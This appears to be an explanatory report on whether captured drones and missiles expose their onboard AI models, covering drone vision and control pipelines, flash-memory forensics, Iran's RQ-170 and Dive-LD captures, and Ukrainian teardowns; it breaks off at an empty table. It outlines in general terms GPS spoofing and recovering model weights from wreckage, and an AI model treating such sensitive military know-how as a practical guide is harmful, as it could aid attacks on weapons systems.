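# Battlefield recovery of drones and missiles as a route to onboard AI models

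## What a captured drone or missile can contain

Armies have long taken apart captured enemy weapons to learn how they work, how to defeat them and who supplied their parts. Sometimes they also copy them. In 1958 an American-made Sidewinder missile lodged unexploded in a Chinese fighter, and Soviet engineers used it to build their own version, the K-13, which required factories and took a couple of years. Some drones and missiles now carry an onboard model, a trained neural network that runs on the weapon's own computer, for example to recognise targets or to match the ground below against stored terrain images. Someone who recovers the weapon can copy the model in seconds if they can read it.

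Some of the small Molniya drones that Russia launched at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in the summer of 2026 failed to explode, and a forensic team examined the wreckage. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian officials said the Nvidia computer in one drone was not encrypted, which let them see its terrain images and examine code listing its target types. It is harder to determine whether someone who recovers such a computer can obtain the neural network's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the network does, as well as images and code. Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from a side at war, so it matters in each case whether that side claimed something, showed it to outsiders, or left outsiders to infer it.

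### From camera frame to steering command

Weapon makers publish little about their software, so the best public guide to what a weapon's computer does in flight is the design of civilian research drones. Their builders publish a great deal and use the same kind of commercial parts found in wreckage.

A camera frame reaches the computer as a grid of brightness values. Software shrinks the grid to a fixed size and passes it through the network's layers in turn. Each layer multiplies its input $x$ by weights $W$, adds a constant $b$ and applies a fixed non-linear function $f$, giving the output $y = f(Wx + b)$. Developers set the values of $W$ and $b$ beforehand by running thousands of labelled images through the network and adjusting the values until its answers improve. These values normally don't change in flight. The last layer produces a list of boxes, each with a position in the frame,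 a class such as "truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

All this fits on edge hardware, meaning computers small enough to carry in the vehicle that can still run a model. *Project SCOUT* (2026), which describes an interceptor drone for perimeter defense, reports an average of 48 frames a second on a Jetson Orin NX, one of Nvidia's small modules. The developers lowered the confidence threshold to 0.06 to avoid losing the target, which produced 30 false detections in a test sequence, and then removed all 30 with a separate filter. Neither the threshold nor the filter is part of the weights, so someone who recovered only the weights would get the false detections again.

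The next step turns a box into a movement. One method, in *Interpretable Fuzzy Inference for UAV Target Tracking Using Bounding-Box Geometry* (2026), takes the centre, area and proportions of the box and computes a command to turn left or right; the direction of the turn agreed with the target's side of the image in about 90% of cases. Another is a control law that engineers call visual servoing. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Denied IBVS-Based Navigation and Collision Avoidance of UAV*, used it to fly a quadrotor of just over a kilogram through gates without satellite navigation. Their software compares what the camera sees with what it ought to see and computes a velocity:

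$$v = -\lambda \hat{L}^{-1}(q - q^*)$$

Here $q$ is the measured position, apparent size and orientation of a printed marker in the image, and $q^*$ is the set of target values. The matrix $\hat{L}$ estimates how the image shifts when the camera moves, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the aircraft reacts. The minus sign makes the difference between $q$ and $q^*$ shrink. A flight controller then converts the velocity into an acceleration, the acceleration into a tilt and a thrust, and those into a command for each rotor.

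That law contains no learned parameters. The same aircraft also carries a neural network that estimates distances from single images about four times a second, but it uses the network only to avoid obstacles. The software treats anything above a value of 900 as an obstacle, a threshold the team found by trial and error.

Recognition and flight control often run on separate computers. In *Design and Structural Validation of a Micro-UAV with On-Board Dynamic Route Planning* (2025), a search-and-rescue design, a Raspberry Pi 5 runs the detector and is connected by serial cable to a Pixhawk 6C, which flies the aircraft. The flight controller also holds the failsafe rules. If the radio link is lost, the aircraft hovers for ten seconds and then flies home, and at 15% battery it lands. A weapon would follow different rules, but they would probably also be stored on the flight controller. An examiner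 who recovers only one of the two boards therefore learns only part of how the aircraft behaves.

The network's purpose differs from weapon to weapon. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, by the American think tank the Institute for the Study of War, lists navigation without GPS, terminal guidance, image recognition, homing and target locking. The Ukrainian guidance module TFL-1 takes control only for the last 500 metres, after the pilot has picked the target, according to *The Fourth Law* by Ukraine's Arms Monitor. A drone of that kind receives the choice of target by radio, so its memory need not contain a list of what to attack, whereas a drone that picks its own target must carry one in some form.

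### What the memory holds

A recognition network is small. The racing drone in *On Your Own* (2025) finds its gates with YOLOv8n, a network with 3.2 million weights. Its builders stored each weight in two bytes, for a total of 6.4 megabytes, about the size of a high-quality photograph. They first exported the network to ONNX, an open file format that holds the architecture (the plan of the layers) and the weights, then used Nvidia's TensorRT to compile it for one type of processor. The compiled file is harder to take apart, but someone who finds it and owns the same module may be able to run it unchanged. Kramer puts the price of a Jetson Orin module at a few hundred dollars.

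Besides the network, a captured weapon can contain a sensor configuration, mission data, logs and cryptographic keys, all of interest to an enemy. The sensor configuration covers which sensors the weapon carries, their calibration and settings, and how their data are prepared and combined. Mission data are the route, terrain images, and target coordinates or classes that the crew loads for one flight. The table ranks these items by how much an enemy can learn from each about the onboard AI.

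| Stored item | Where it usually sits | What an enemy can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, with the architecture | Drive or memory card of the main computer | How the network answers any picture at all, by running it |
| Application code | The same drive | Target classes, thresholds, conditions for attacking or breaking off |
| Sensor configuration | Partly in the hardware, partly in files | What input the network needs, and which conditions may blind it |
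| Mission data | The same drive; the route often also in the flight controller | The target and route of one flight |
| Logs | Often a card in the flight controller | What the weapon did, perhaps where it started |
| Cryptographic keys | A protected area of the processor, or a separate chip | Nothing about behaviour, but perhaps access to the other items |

The order is a matter of judgement and depends on who is using the table. An air-defence commander may well put mission data first, since they show where the next wave is likely to go, but they lose their value quickly. Weights stay useful until the owner retrains the network. Keys are hard to rank because a key unique to one drone opens only the wreck the finder already has, while a key shared across a production run is worth more than everything else in the table.

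Sensor configuration ranks above mission data because weights are of little use without it. A network trained on infrared pictures performs poorly on daylight ones, and scaling brightness values incorrectly can spoil the results of a sound network. An examiner can see part of the configuration by opening the weapon. UNITED24 Media's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* lists a 14-megapixel camera, a Jetson module and a laser rangefinder in one recovered weapon. An examiner can learn how that camera is calibrated, and what the software does to a frame before the network receives it, only from files or by experiment.

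### Chip, code and weights

An examiner can thus know a weapon's AI at three levels, and public reports about wreckage often slide from one to the next.

At the lowest level of examination, the examiner has only identified a chip. In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence service found a Jetson Orin in Russia's new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile, and wrote in *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2026) that this "may indicate" the use of AI. The caution is justified, because a Jetson is a general computer for video and can run ordinary geometry, like the geometry that steers Wang and colleagues' quadrotor, as readily as a neural network. The chip shows only that the missile could carry an onboard model. The same limit applies to the MS-series Shahed drone that the service dismantled in 2025, in which it found an infrared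 camera and a Jetson Orin. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) relays the service's statement that the module allows the drone to compare camera images with loaded models and select targets. That statement describes what the hardware permits, but does not establish whether anyone read the software.

Missing parts can be better evidence than those present. Ukrainian specialists who examined Russia's larger Orion drone found no computer of the kind onboard AI usually needs. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes from this that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automatic assistance, despite what its maker had announced. The Russian V2U drone lacks the parts through which an operator would control it, but it has a capable computer, and observers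 have seen it pick targets. Bondar therefore writes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. This is a good inference, but it depends on the drone's observed behavior as well as its hardware.

Code also shows an examiner how the developers intended a drone or missile to behave. For example, a list of classes that includes "propane tank" shows that they wanted the drone to find propane tanks. The list doesn't show how often the drone finds one or mistakes a water heater for one. Code may also contain functions that the developers left in but never switched on.

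An examiner needs the model's weights to test the network directly. Anyone who has them, knows the architecture and can prepare the input correctly can run the model outside the drone, feed it ten thousand pictures of their own vehicles under different nets and paints, and count how many it misses. An examination without the weights can't provide this kind of knowledge, so anyone who claims to have "read" a drone's AI should make clear whether they can run such tests.

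### White-box and black-box knowledge

In computer security, white-box knowledge of a model means full knowledge of its architecture and weights, while black-box knowledge covers only its inputs and outputs. An examiner's knowledge may fall between the two. For example, the examiner may learn from file names that a drone uses a YOLO network, whose architecture is public, but still lack the weights. The examiner can then train a surrogate model to imitate the drone's model.

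Even black-box knowledge of a model requires a device that still works, or at least a file that still runs, so that the examiner can try inputs on it. Someone who watches a drone fly into a fuel tank sees one output and can only guess at the input.

Researchers who study attacks on neural networks often assume white-box knowledge, meaning that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. This follows a tradition that goes back at least to 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy of the system and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. One reason for the assumption is that a defence that holds against an opponent who knows everything will also hold against one who knows less. It is also practical, because a researcher who has the weights can compute exactly how each pixel affects the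 model's answer, and so find the worst-case image much faster than by trial and error.

But the assumption is a precaution and doesn't measure how often an enemy actually gets the weights. For a captured weapon, that depends on several conditions. The storage must survive. The stored files must be unencrypted at rest (readable without a key), or the finder must get around the encryption. The file must be in a form the finder can use, and that version must still be in service by the time the finder understands it. Whether each condition is met depends on the particular weapon.

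Researchers at an institution of Ukraine's Defence Ministry estimate that an effective countermeasure takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can introduce further modifications after two or three (Laichter, 2026, *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*). Those figures cover drones in general. Onboard models may change even faster, at least where the other side has the data and people to retrain them, because new weights are easier to distribute than a new antenna.

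### How examiners work through a wreck

Before AI specialists can examine a weapon, somebody has to find the wreck before souvenir hunters take parts or rain damages them, and bomb-disposal specialists have to deal with the warhead and fuze. A weapon that failed to explode is the most useful to the laboratory but also the most dangerous to recover. Bomb disposal also determines much of what is left to study, because the safest way to deal with a doubtful warhead is to blow it up where it lies, which destroys the onboard computer too.

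At the institution that Laichter visited, the researchers first identify and document a drone's basic features. They then take the weapon apart in a teardown, mapping its internal systems, tracing the components to their manufacturers and working out what each part contributes to the flight. The results can be quite precise. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence identified American and European components only months old at launch in a Geran-4 jet drone that came down over Kyiv Oblast in August 2026. Bondar's study counts 705 AI-relevant components from Russian unmanned systems, including processors, memory units and sensors. American firms supplied about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory.

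Researchers can identify a part without knowing what it does. A week or two before Laichter's visit, the researchers had found a magnetometer, a sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, in a Geran drone. They could read the maker's mark on its chip and suspected that it keeps the drone on course under jamming, but they were still investigating its purpose and whether Russia could install it in large numbers.

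After listing the parts of a captured drone or missile, analysts examine its stored data, which is the decisive step in recovering an onboard model. Forensic practice is to copy every memory chip or drive in full first and work only on the copy, because even starting a device can alter its data. Analysts then look for the operating system, programs, settings and any files in known model formats. If the files are readable, a competent engineer may recognise a common neural network within a day. Encryption, or a secure boot system that lets the device run only its owner's software, can permanently block the analysis at this stage.

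Several kinds of organisation do this, with different aims:

- Military technical intelligence wants countermeasures and, at times, copies. In Ukraine the Defence Intelligence service works together with research institutions and publishes many of the parts it identifies on its War&Sanctions portal, 35 of them in the batch that included the Monochrome's Jetson.
- Front-line units run workshops of their own. Матюшенко (2026), in *Що бачить російський дрон* ("What a Russian drone sees"), describes one that belongs to an electronic-warfare unit of Ukraine's marines, where specialists analyse the construction, software and radio frequencies of drones almost without a break.
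- Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, records the markings on weapons from war zones and asks manufacturers whom they sold the parts to. Its interest is the supply chain, for which the lowest level of knowledge is enough.

In June 2026 Ukraine's Defence Ministry opened TrophyLab, a platform that gives defence companies, scientists and partner governments access to its research on captured weapons. Forces News' *Russia's weapons secrets on a plate* reports a stock of more than 115 samples and 225 completed studies. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Launches TrophyLab Program to Share Captured Russian Weapon Tech With Allies*, contributors include military units, the intelligence and security services and scientific institutions, and verified users can request physical samples. This sharing somewhat raises the risk for the owner of a lost weapon, because one readable module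 may reach every ally of the finder, including some with far better laboratories.

### What survives impact, fire and water

Working memory loses its contents soon after the power fails, including the last camera frames and anything the computer had decrypted only for use. Flash memory stores data as trapped electric charge and needs no power to keep it. A flash chip is a small piece of silicon in hard plastic, with no moving parts, so it can outlast the board around it. Broken solder joints make recovering the data harder, but a crack through the silicon is a much more serious problem.

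The smaller Jetson Orin modules have no large built-in storage. The operating system and the AI model are stored on a separate drive or memory card, which can break off on impact. A photograph of a recovered module therefore does not prove that anyone recovered the data.

Published forensic work suggests that data in flash memory is hard to destroy by accident. *Investigation of Data Deletion Vulnerabilities in NAND Flash Memory Based Storage* (2020) cites earlier research in which examiners recovered data from USB sticks subjected to excess voltage, soaking, burning in petrol, stamping and hammering. It also cites experiments in which solid-state drives held several copies of the same data, so examiners could recover deleted files. These copies exist because flash cannot overwrite data in place, so the drive writes the new version elsewhere and clears the old one later. If a drone deletes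 its mission file in the last seconds of flight, most of the file may still be recoverable.

*World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (2026) reports the recovery of all the essential data from a car's airbag control unit after a severe accident. Both the processor and the memory chip had visible holes in their packages, probably from overvoltage. The team used a scanning electron microscope and a preparation method it had developed itself. This was a single unit, so the result shows that recovery is possible but not how likely it is. The memory chip in an airbag unit also typically holds only some kilobytes, while a small neural network takes up several megabytes somewhere on a drive of many gigabytes, whose memory cells are stacked in dozens of layers. The microscope method is unproven on a drive of that size and structure.

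Partial recovery is more useful for some items than for others. Half a set of terrain images is still useful for working out a route, and a fragment of code may contain the list of targets. But a neural network missing one layer will usually give useless answers, because every later layer works on the missing layer's output.

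## Iran's captures of the RQ-170 in 2011 and the Dive-LD in 2026

The two American drones whose capture Iran has publicised most suffered little impact damage. The RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance aircraft, reached the ground in December 2011 with a dented wing and a damaged belly. The Dive-LD, an uncrewed submarine, was almost whole when the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a force separate from Iran's regular military, took it out of the water in September 2026. Examiners seldom get hardware in such good condition. Iran later built a family of aircraft in the shape of the RQ-170. Its commanders have repeatedly said that they also read the aircraft's data, but the public evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they copied the shape.

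### How the RQ-170 came down

Lockheed Martin built the RQ-170, which the US first deployed in Afghanistan in 2009. The US has published little about it. The Aviationist (2026) describes it as a small flying wing, an aircraft without a separate fuselage or tail, that is hard to detect on radar. It can carry a camera for visible and infrared light, and a radar that images the ground and detects moving vehicles. On 4 or 5 December 2011 (accounts differ), one came down near Kashmar, about 140 miles inside north-eastern Iran. State television soon showed it on display, with anti-American banners hanging over its underside.

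Iran said that its electronic-warfare specialists had brought down the RQ-170. The fullest version came from an unnamed engineer working on the aircraft, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. By his account, the specialists first jammed the radio link, which made the aircraft fall back on its autopilot. They then fed it false satellite-navigation signals (spoofing), so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said that the two places were at almost the same altitude, but that the difference of a few metres damaged the aircraft's belly, which was why the banners covered it.

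Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic-warfare specialist, told the newspaper that such a diversion was possible, though not easy. The damage fits the engineer's story, but it would fit an uncontrolled belly landing just as well. US officials said the aircraft malfunctioned during a CIA mission over Afghanistan and drifted across the border, according to East Idaho News' *Iran Says It Has Recovered Data from Captured US Drone*. Pentagon spokesman John Kirby denied that hostile activity "of any kind" had brought it down, as ABC News' *Iran* (2012) reported. At first, the officials could not explain how Iran had obtained the aircraft in such good condition. Nobody has published flight data that would settle the matter.

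The engineer said Iran developed the technique by taking apart simpler American drones it had captured or shot down earlier. If he was right, Iran had already benefited from captured hardware before it got the RQ-170. Knowing how an autopilot reacts to a lost radio link and a false position is a limited form of black-box knowledge that can be used without reading the code.

President Barack Obama publicly asked Iran to return the RQ-170 (Stone and Jeans, 2026, *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*), but Iran refused. Within about ten days of the loss, Iranian lawmakers claimed to be in the last steps of breaking into the aircraft's "secret code". The engineer said the Guards who found it knew it might be rigged to self-destruct but were too excited to stay away.

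### The details Iran offered as proof

On 22 April 2012 General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the IRGC's aerospace force, announced that his experts had read the aircraft's memory. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012) relays the details he gave:

- The US took the aircraft to California on 16 October 2010 for technical work and to Kandahar, in Afghanistan, on 18 November.
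- It flew from Afghanistan but had faults that American specialists there could not fix.
- In December 2010 it went to Los Angeles, where technicians tested its sensors.
- It flew over Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan two weeks before US forces killed the al-Qaeda leader there in May 2011.

Hajizadeh said his experts could not have known these things without access to the aircraft's software and hard disks, and that he was disclosing them to show the Americans how far Iran had got. Wynne's *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?* quotes him as saying the experts were "fully dominant" over the aircraft's sections and programs. Hajizadeh also said Iran was building a copy.

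The White House declined to comment on Iran's claims. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said he would "seriously question" Iran's ability to do what it claimed, according to the Jewish Policy Center, an American advocacy group. TheJournal.ie's *Iran claims data found in spy drone* reported that a US senator called the claims "bluster". Independent experts said Iran could have taken information about the aircraft's activities, including its part in the bin Laden raid, from press reports, according to the New York Times, as quoted by the blog emptywheel.

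The objection is strong for the bin Laden flight, because newspapers had already linked the RQ-170 to that operation. It is weaker for the maintenance history, since newspapers don't normally report when a particular aircraft went to a workshop. But only the US could check those dates, and it seems never to have publicly confirmed or corrected them. Even if they are right, they could have come from an inspection label on a component rather than from the memory. At most, the April details suggest that someone read a maintenance log. Outsiders can't learn anything from them about the flight software or the programs that processed the sensors' data.

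Hajizadeh also made two separate technical claims. The first was that Iran had recovered part of the data after it had been erased, which is plausible because examiners can often recover deleted files. The second was that his experts had overcome codes and passwords. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran's cyber prowess* interpreted this as a signal that Iran could break the encryption.

Hajizadeh may have meant something easier than breaking encryption. A log in an undocumented format also looks like a mass of codes and characters until an engineer works out which bytes hold the date and which the temperature, a task that takes patience but no key. Proper encryption is much harder to break. A 128-bit key, the shortest that the US government's standard cipher allows, has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion every second would need around $10^{19}$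 years to try them all. If Iran did read data encrypted this way, it almost certainly found the key or a mistake in how the Americans had used the cipher, but Hajizadeh described neither.

In December 2012 he announced that Iran had now decoded everything. AP's *Iran* (2012) noted that this might mean technicians had broken the encryption. But he had told state television in April that "all of this has been decoded", so either he overstated the progress in April or his December announcement repeated earlier news. emptywheel's *Iran Claims to Have Decoded All Data From Captured ScanEagle and RQ-170* quotes him as saying in December that Iran knew "each and every step it has taken", which again concerned the aircraft's history.

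In February 2013 Iranian state television broadcast a half-hour programme on the RQ-170 with black-and-white video, shot partly from the air and partly from the ground. One image purportedly shows a US drone landing at Kandahar, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran airs footage allegedly from captured US drone*.

This footage is the best public evidence that Iran recovered any data, and The Aviationist now treats it as genuine. Some doubt remains about where it came from. By 2009, militants in Iraq had used cheap software to record live video from American Predator drones, which sent it unencrypted. Interception is conceivable here too, though the RQ-170 was a far more secret aircraft and may well have had a better-protected link. If the footage did come from the aircraft's storage, then some video files survived and Iran could play them. Such files are output from the sensor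 system, and playing them doesn't require the programs that steered the camera or processed the radar's signals.

### What the copied airframe proves

Iran's copying of the RQ-170 is much better documented. On 11 May 2014 Iran displayed a full-size replica, the Shahed-171 Simorgh, beside the original. AIN's *Iran Claims First Flight of Reverse Engineered RQ-170 Drone* reported Iran's claim of a first flight that November. In October 2016 the IRGC released photographs of an attack version, the Shahed-191 Saeqeh (also spelled Saegheh), which can carry four guided bombs. An Iranian defence analyst cited by The Aviationist puts the Shahed-191 at 60% of the original's size and the Shahed-161 at 40%, and also lists piston-engined versions in both sizes.

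A promotional video from November 2023 shows workers lifting drone bodies, probably made of fibreglass, out of moulds and fitting large electronic components, while a technician operates a computer connected to one of the drones. Other scenes show a launch from a moving car and strikes on ground targets, which some sources place in Syria and Iraq. Iran had thus learned to manufacture the drone's shape, and it probably used some of the aircraft in combat.

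The outer shape is the easiest part of a captured aircraft to copy. Engineers can measure it with a laser scanner, without power, passwords or knowledge of how the computers work. Matching the aircraft's radar stealth is harder because it also depends on coatings, internal structure and the engine's air intake. The control software cannot be worked out from the shape.

An autopilot contains gains, numbers that set how far it moves a control surface to correct a given error. Let $s$ be the size of a copy relative to the original. If the average density and the speed stay the same, the turning force $M$ that a control surface produces grows with $s^3$, while the aircraft's resistance to being turned, its moment of inertia $I$, grows with $s^5$. The angular acceleration $\alpha$ is therefore

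$$\alpha = \frac{M}{I} \propto \frac{s^3}{s^5} = \frac{1}{s^2}$$

For a 40% copy this gives $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$. The same flap movement turns the small aircraft about six times as sharply, so an autopilot with the American gains would overcorrect wildly. Real copies also differ in density, speed and engine, which changes the numbers again. Iran's engineers must at least have worked out new gains for the smaller versions. The simplest explanation is that they used their own autopilot, as they would have had to for any other new drone. These aircraft's ability to fly shows that Iran can control a flying wing, which is an achievement because tailless aircraft are hard to keep stable, but it is not evidence that anybody read Lockheed Martin's code.

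On 2 April 2026, in the fifth week of the American campaign against Iran, US Central Command published a video of air strikes that destroyed a flying-wing drone on the ground. Observers thought it was a Shahed-171 or a Shahed-191. The Aviationist noted that the targets may have been decoys, because the missile launcher in the same video blew up without the secondary explosions that its fuel or warheads should have caused, and the video ends before the debris settles. From above, a decoy with only the outer shape of an aircraft is hard to tell from a working one. If the drone was real, the strike confirms that Iran still had aircraft of this design nearly fifteen years after capturing the RQ-170, but the video shows nothing about their computers.

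Outsiders would need other evidence to conclude that Iran had recovered the software. Iran could publish a code listing or a file of sensor settings, or show the original flight computer running on a bench. The US could find American code in the wreck of an Iranian copy. None of this appears to have happened in public. The public evidence is limited to the footage for sensor processing and Hajizadeh's word for encryption.

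Hajizadeh announced success in April and again in December, choosing examples meant to impress the Americans. A page of decoded software would have impressed them far more than a workshop date, so his failure to produce one counts somewhat against the larger claims. Iran could still have read parts of the software and kept them to itself, since a careful intelligence service has good reason to hide what it can read so that the owner doesn't change it.

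The RQ-170 may not have had an onboard AI model. Published accounts mention an autopilot and sensors but no neural network, and the aircraft was in service several years before neural networks became the usual way to recognise objects in images. The case is therefore evidence about how a state exploits a captured computer, and only indirectly about the theft of model weights.

### The Dive-LD

On 8 September 2026 the IRGC announced that its navy had captured a Dive-LD at dawn at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz, in what it called a complex intelligence operation. The Dive-LD, made by the Californian defence company Anduril, is a torpedo-shaped craft with a 3D-printed exterior. It is 5.8 metres long and weighs close to three tons. It can dive to 6,000 metres and stay out for about ten days.

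This time outsiders could check the capture within hours. Naval News' *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model* compared Iran's photograph with the known design and found the same nose cone, flood holes, short transparent mast and X-shaped rudders. Binnie's *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV* noted that the lettering on the side read "DI E-LD", with the V missing. Anduril confirmed that it had lost a craft in the region.

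The two sides again disagree about how Iran captured the craft. CENTCOM spokesman Tim Hawkins said it had malfunctioned and been dead in the water for more than a day before the Iranians took it (Vincent 2026, *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*). The IRGC had announced on 6 September that it had attacked an American uncrewed submarine in the same waters, but did not connect that attack with the capture. The Americans did not destroy the craft before or during the recovery, and TWZ's *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* infers from this that they no longer knew where it was.

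Hawkins also said that the craft was an older model, had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar. Anduril announced the first delivery to the US Navy only in April 2025, so even an older model would be fairly new. The claim about data depends on what the US counts as sensitive. The Pentagon says the craft was surveying regional waters, and survey craft normally store their measurements. TWZ notes that the US has been guiding merchant ships along the Omani coast and needs accurate maps of the seabed there. A record of where the Americans had searched, and for how long, could also interest the side that lays the mines. The published US statements don't mention the craft's software.

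Anduril presented the loss as expected. A spokesperson told Ali and Brock (*Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026) that the Dive-LD is attritable, meaning cheap enough that its owner accepts losing it in use. Founder Palmer Luckey wrote that this one had worked for thousands of hours over several months, in places where capture is expected. DefenseScoop, an American defence news site, had reported in 2024 that each Dive-LD could cost about $2.5 million. That is cheap for a submarine, but it would buy several thousand Jetson modules at the few hundred dollars each that Kramer quotes.

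The US government has shown more concern about losing drones to Iran in the past. Obama asked Iran to return the RQ-170 in 2011, and Stone and Jeans recall that in 2022 the US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter when an Iranian vessel tried to tow away a Saildrone, a small uncrewed surface craft. The government's calm in 2026 may reflect confidence in the Dive-LD's protection, or the government may be playing down the loss because it cannot get the drone back.

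### What the Dive-LD's software could give away

A submerged craft needs more autonomy than an aircraft. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, and satellite navigation doesn't work below the surface, so the Dive-LD must track its position, avoid obstacles and carry out its survey with little or no outside help. Neither the US Navy nor Anduril appears to have published how it does this. It may use trained networks (for instance, to pick out mines in sonar images), conventional rules and geometry, or both.

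Sandboxx (2026) expects the Dive-LD's capture to reveal few highly classified secrets, because Anduril used as many off-the-shelf parts as it could and 3D-printed much of the rest. It adds that Lattice, the company's AI software for command and control, runs largely outside the vehicle, though Iran might still learn something about it. Even if the vehicle's storage survives, it won't contain a network that runs on a server ashore. Any network that must work underwater has to be on board, so a craft that can do more without a link may generally give its finder more to recover.

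Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Stone and Jeans of Reuters that Iranian engineers "could definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems" but that the software has built-in defences. This distinction is consistent with what happened to the RQ-170, but it is Clark's informed judgement, and the report doesn't specify whether the defences are encrypted storage, automatic erasure or something else. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, another think tank, thought the Dive-LD's capture could help the IRGC improve its own designs. Analysts did not expect it to give Iran a decisive military advantage.

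The Dive-LD may still have had power after its capture, which could matter more than its price or the age of the model. Iran's embassy in Ghana joked on X that the craft was fully intact and "still blinking". The joke is poor evidence, but the phrase "dead in the water" does not rule out power, since it may mean only that the craft had stopped moving. If the computer was still on, its working memory might have held keys and decrypted files, which encryption at rest does not protect.

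Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, said in *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026) that the capture of the Dive-LD could expose American technology, navigation data and knowledge of the seabed. Two weeks after the capture, an IRGC spokesman said that reverse engineering would begin, according to Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026). But from September to early December 2026, Iran appears to have published no pictures of the opened hull or circuit boards, and no files from the drone.

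On 27 September the IRGC said it had captured another American underwater drone, a smaller REMUS 600, and had given it to specialists for data recovery, according to Xinhua's *Iran's IRGC says captured 2nd U.S. unmanned submersible in Hormuz Strait* (2026). Hawkins replied that the US had positive control of all its operational drones, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Iran's Revolutionary Guard captured American underwater drone* (2026). That wording might not cover a drone that had already broken down. Without a confirmation like Anduril's, this capture remains a claim.

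### The two captures compared

| | RQ-170 (2011) | Dive-LD (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition at capture | Dented wing and damaged belly, otherwise largely whole | Largely whole; dead in the water for over a day, by the US account |
| Autonomy on board | Autopilot that takes over when the radio link fails, according to the Iranian engineer | Can work for about ten days without returning; methods unpublished |
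| Protection | Erased data, codes and passwords, by Iran's account | Built-in software defences, according to Clark; details unpublished |
| What Iran has claimed | That it decoded all the data and copied the aircraft | That it would begin reverse engineering |
| What Iran has shown | Video said to come from the aircraft; copies of the airframe | The outside of the craft |

The entries on protection rest on the weakest evidence. The evidence for the RQ-170 comes from a general who had strong reason to exaggerate the obstacles, and the evidence for the Dive-LD comes from an analyst who spoke the day after it was lost.

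Much of what was secret about the RQ-170 was its shape, so Iran gained something important even if it never read any of the drone's data. The Dive-LD's printed hull and commercial parts reveal less, although a design that survives at 6,000 metres is still worth studying. More of its value probably lies in its software and survey records, which Iran can reach only through the computer. Iran can also ask other countries for help. It showed Russian experts several American drones in July 2011, months before it had the RQ-170, and TWZ thinks it could share the Dive-LD with Russia or with China, whose navy has a large underwater-drone programme.

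Iran has not yet disclosed the contents of the Dive-LD, but it is too early to conclude that it failed to extract them. After capturing the RQ-170, Iran took four and a half months to release the first details from its memory, fourteen months to broadcast footage and twenty-nine months to display a copy. At the same pace, the first details from the Dive-LD would appear in late January 2027 and the first recordings that November. That leaves Anduril and the US Navy time to change keys and replace software on the craft still in service, provided they assume that Iran can read what it captured.

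## What teardowns in the Russia–Ukraine war have revealed

Ukraine collects Russian wrecks almost every day, whereas Iran has had only a handful of American drones to examine. Ukraine's military intelligence service publishes lists of the parts. The lists show that Russia puts computers capable of running AI into weapons ranging from small propeller drones to a cruise missile, but they contain little about software. The best-known cases are the Lancet, the V2U, the MS series of the Shahed, the S-71M Monochrome missile and the Molniya. In the published accounts of these five, Ukrainian officials describe files from the onboard computer only for the Molniya, and they do not mention the model's weights.

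### The War&Sanctions database

The War&Sanctions database held 4,876 component records and 170 weapon entries on 27 June 2025, according to the portal's own page, *Components in the aggressor's weapon* (2025). The totals were 5,816 and 202 in August 2026 (LB.ua, *DIU identifies more than 5,800 foreign components in Russian weapons*, 2026), and 6,377 and 214 on 13 November 2026 (Jackson, *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, 2026). All three counts average 29 or 30 components per weapon, which suggests that the database grows mainly because examiners add new weapons, and much less because they return to old ones.

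Jackson, an American lawyer, found only nine records that name Nvidia as the manufacturer. They cover the Lancet, the V2U, the Shahed-136, the Monochrome, the Klyn drone and two kinds of drone from the Russian maker Zala. Jackson points out that each record can represent one module or thousands of identical ones, so the number of records doesn't show the number of weapons. The nine records are also a minimum for AI-capable hardware, because a search for Nvidia misses computers built around other companies' processors. None of them covers the Molniya, although Ukraine has disclosed more about the software in that case than in any other.

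Ukraine built the database to cut off Russia's supply of parts. On the portal, it asks governments to ban re-exports to Russia and manufacturers to check their customers more carefully. Presidential adviser Vladyslav Vlasiuk said Ukraine had given other governments hundreds of serial numbers from recovered parts, and urged them to "investigate and stop this", according to the Ukrainian president's office. For this purpose, an examiner needs the maker's name, the part number and preferably a date, and does not have to switch the part on.

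The table separates what examiners found in the five weapons from what they or others concluded. "None reported" means the published accounts describe no files from the device.

| Weapon | Date of the finding | Processor | Sensors | Read from the device | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
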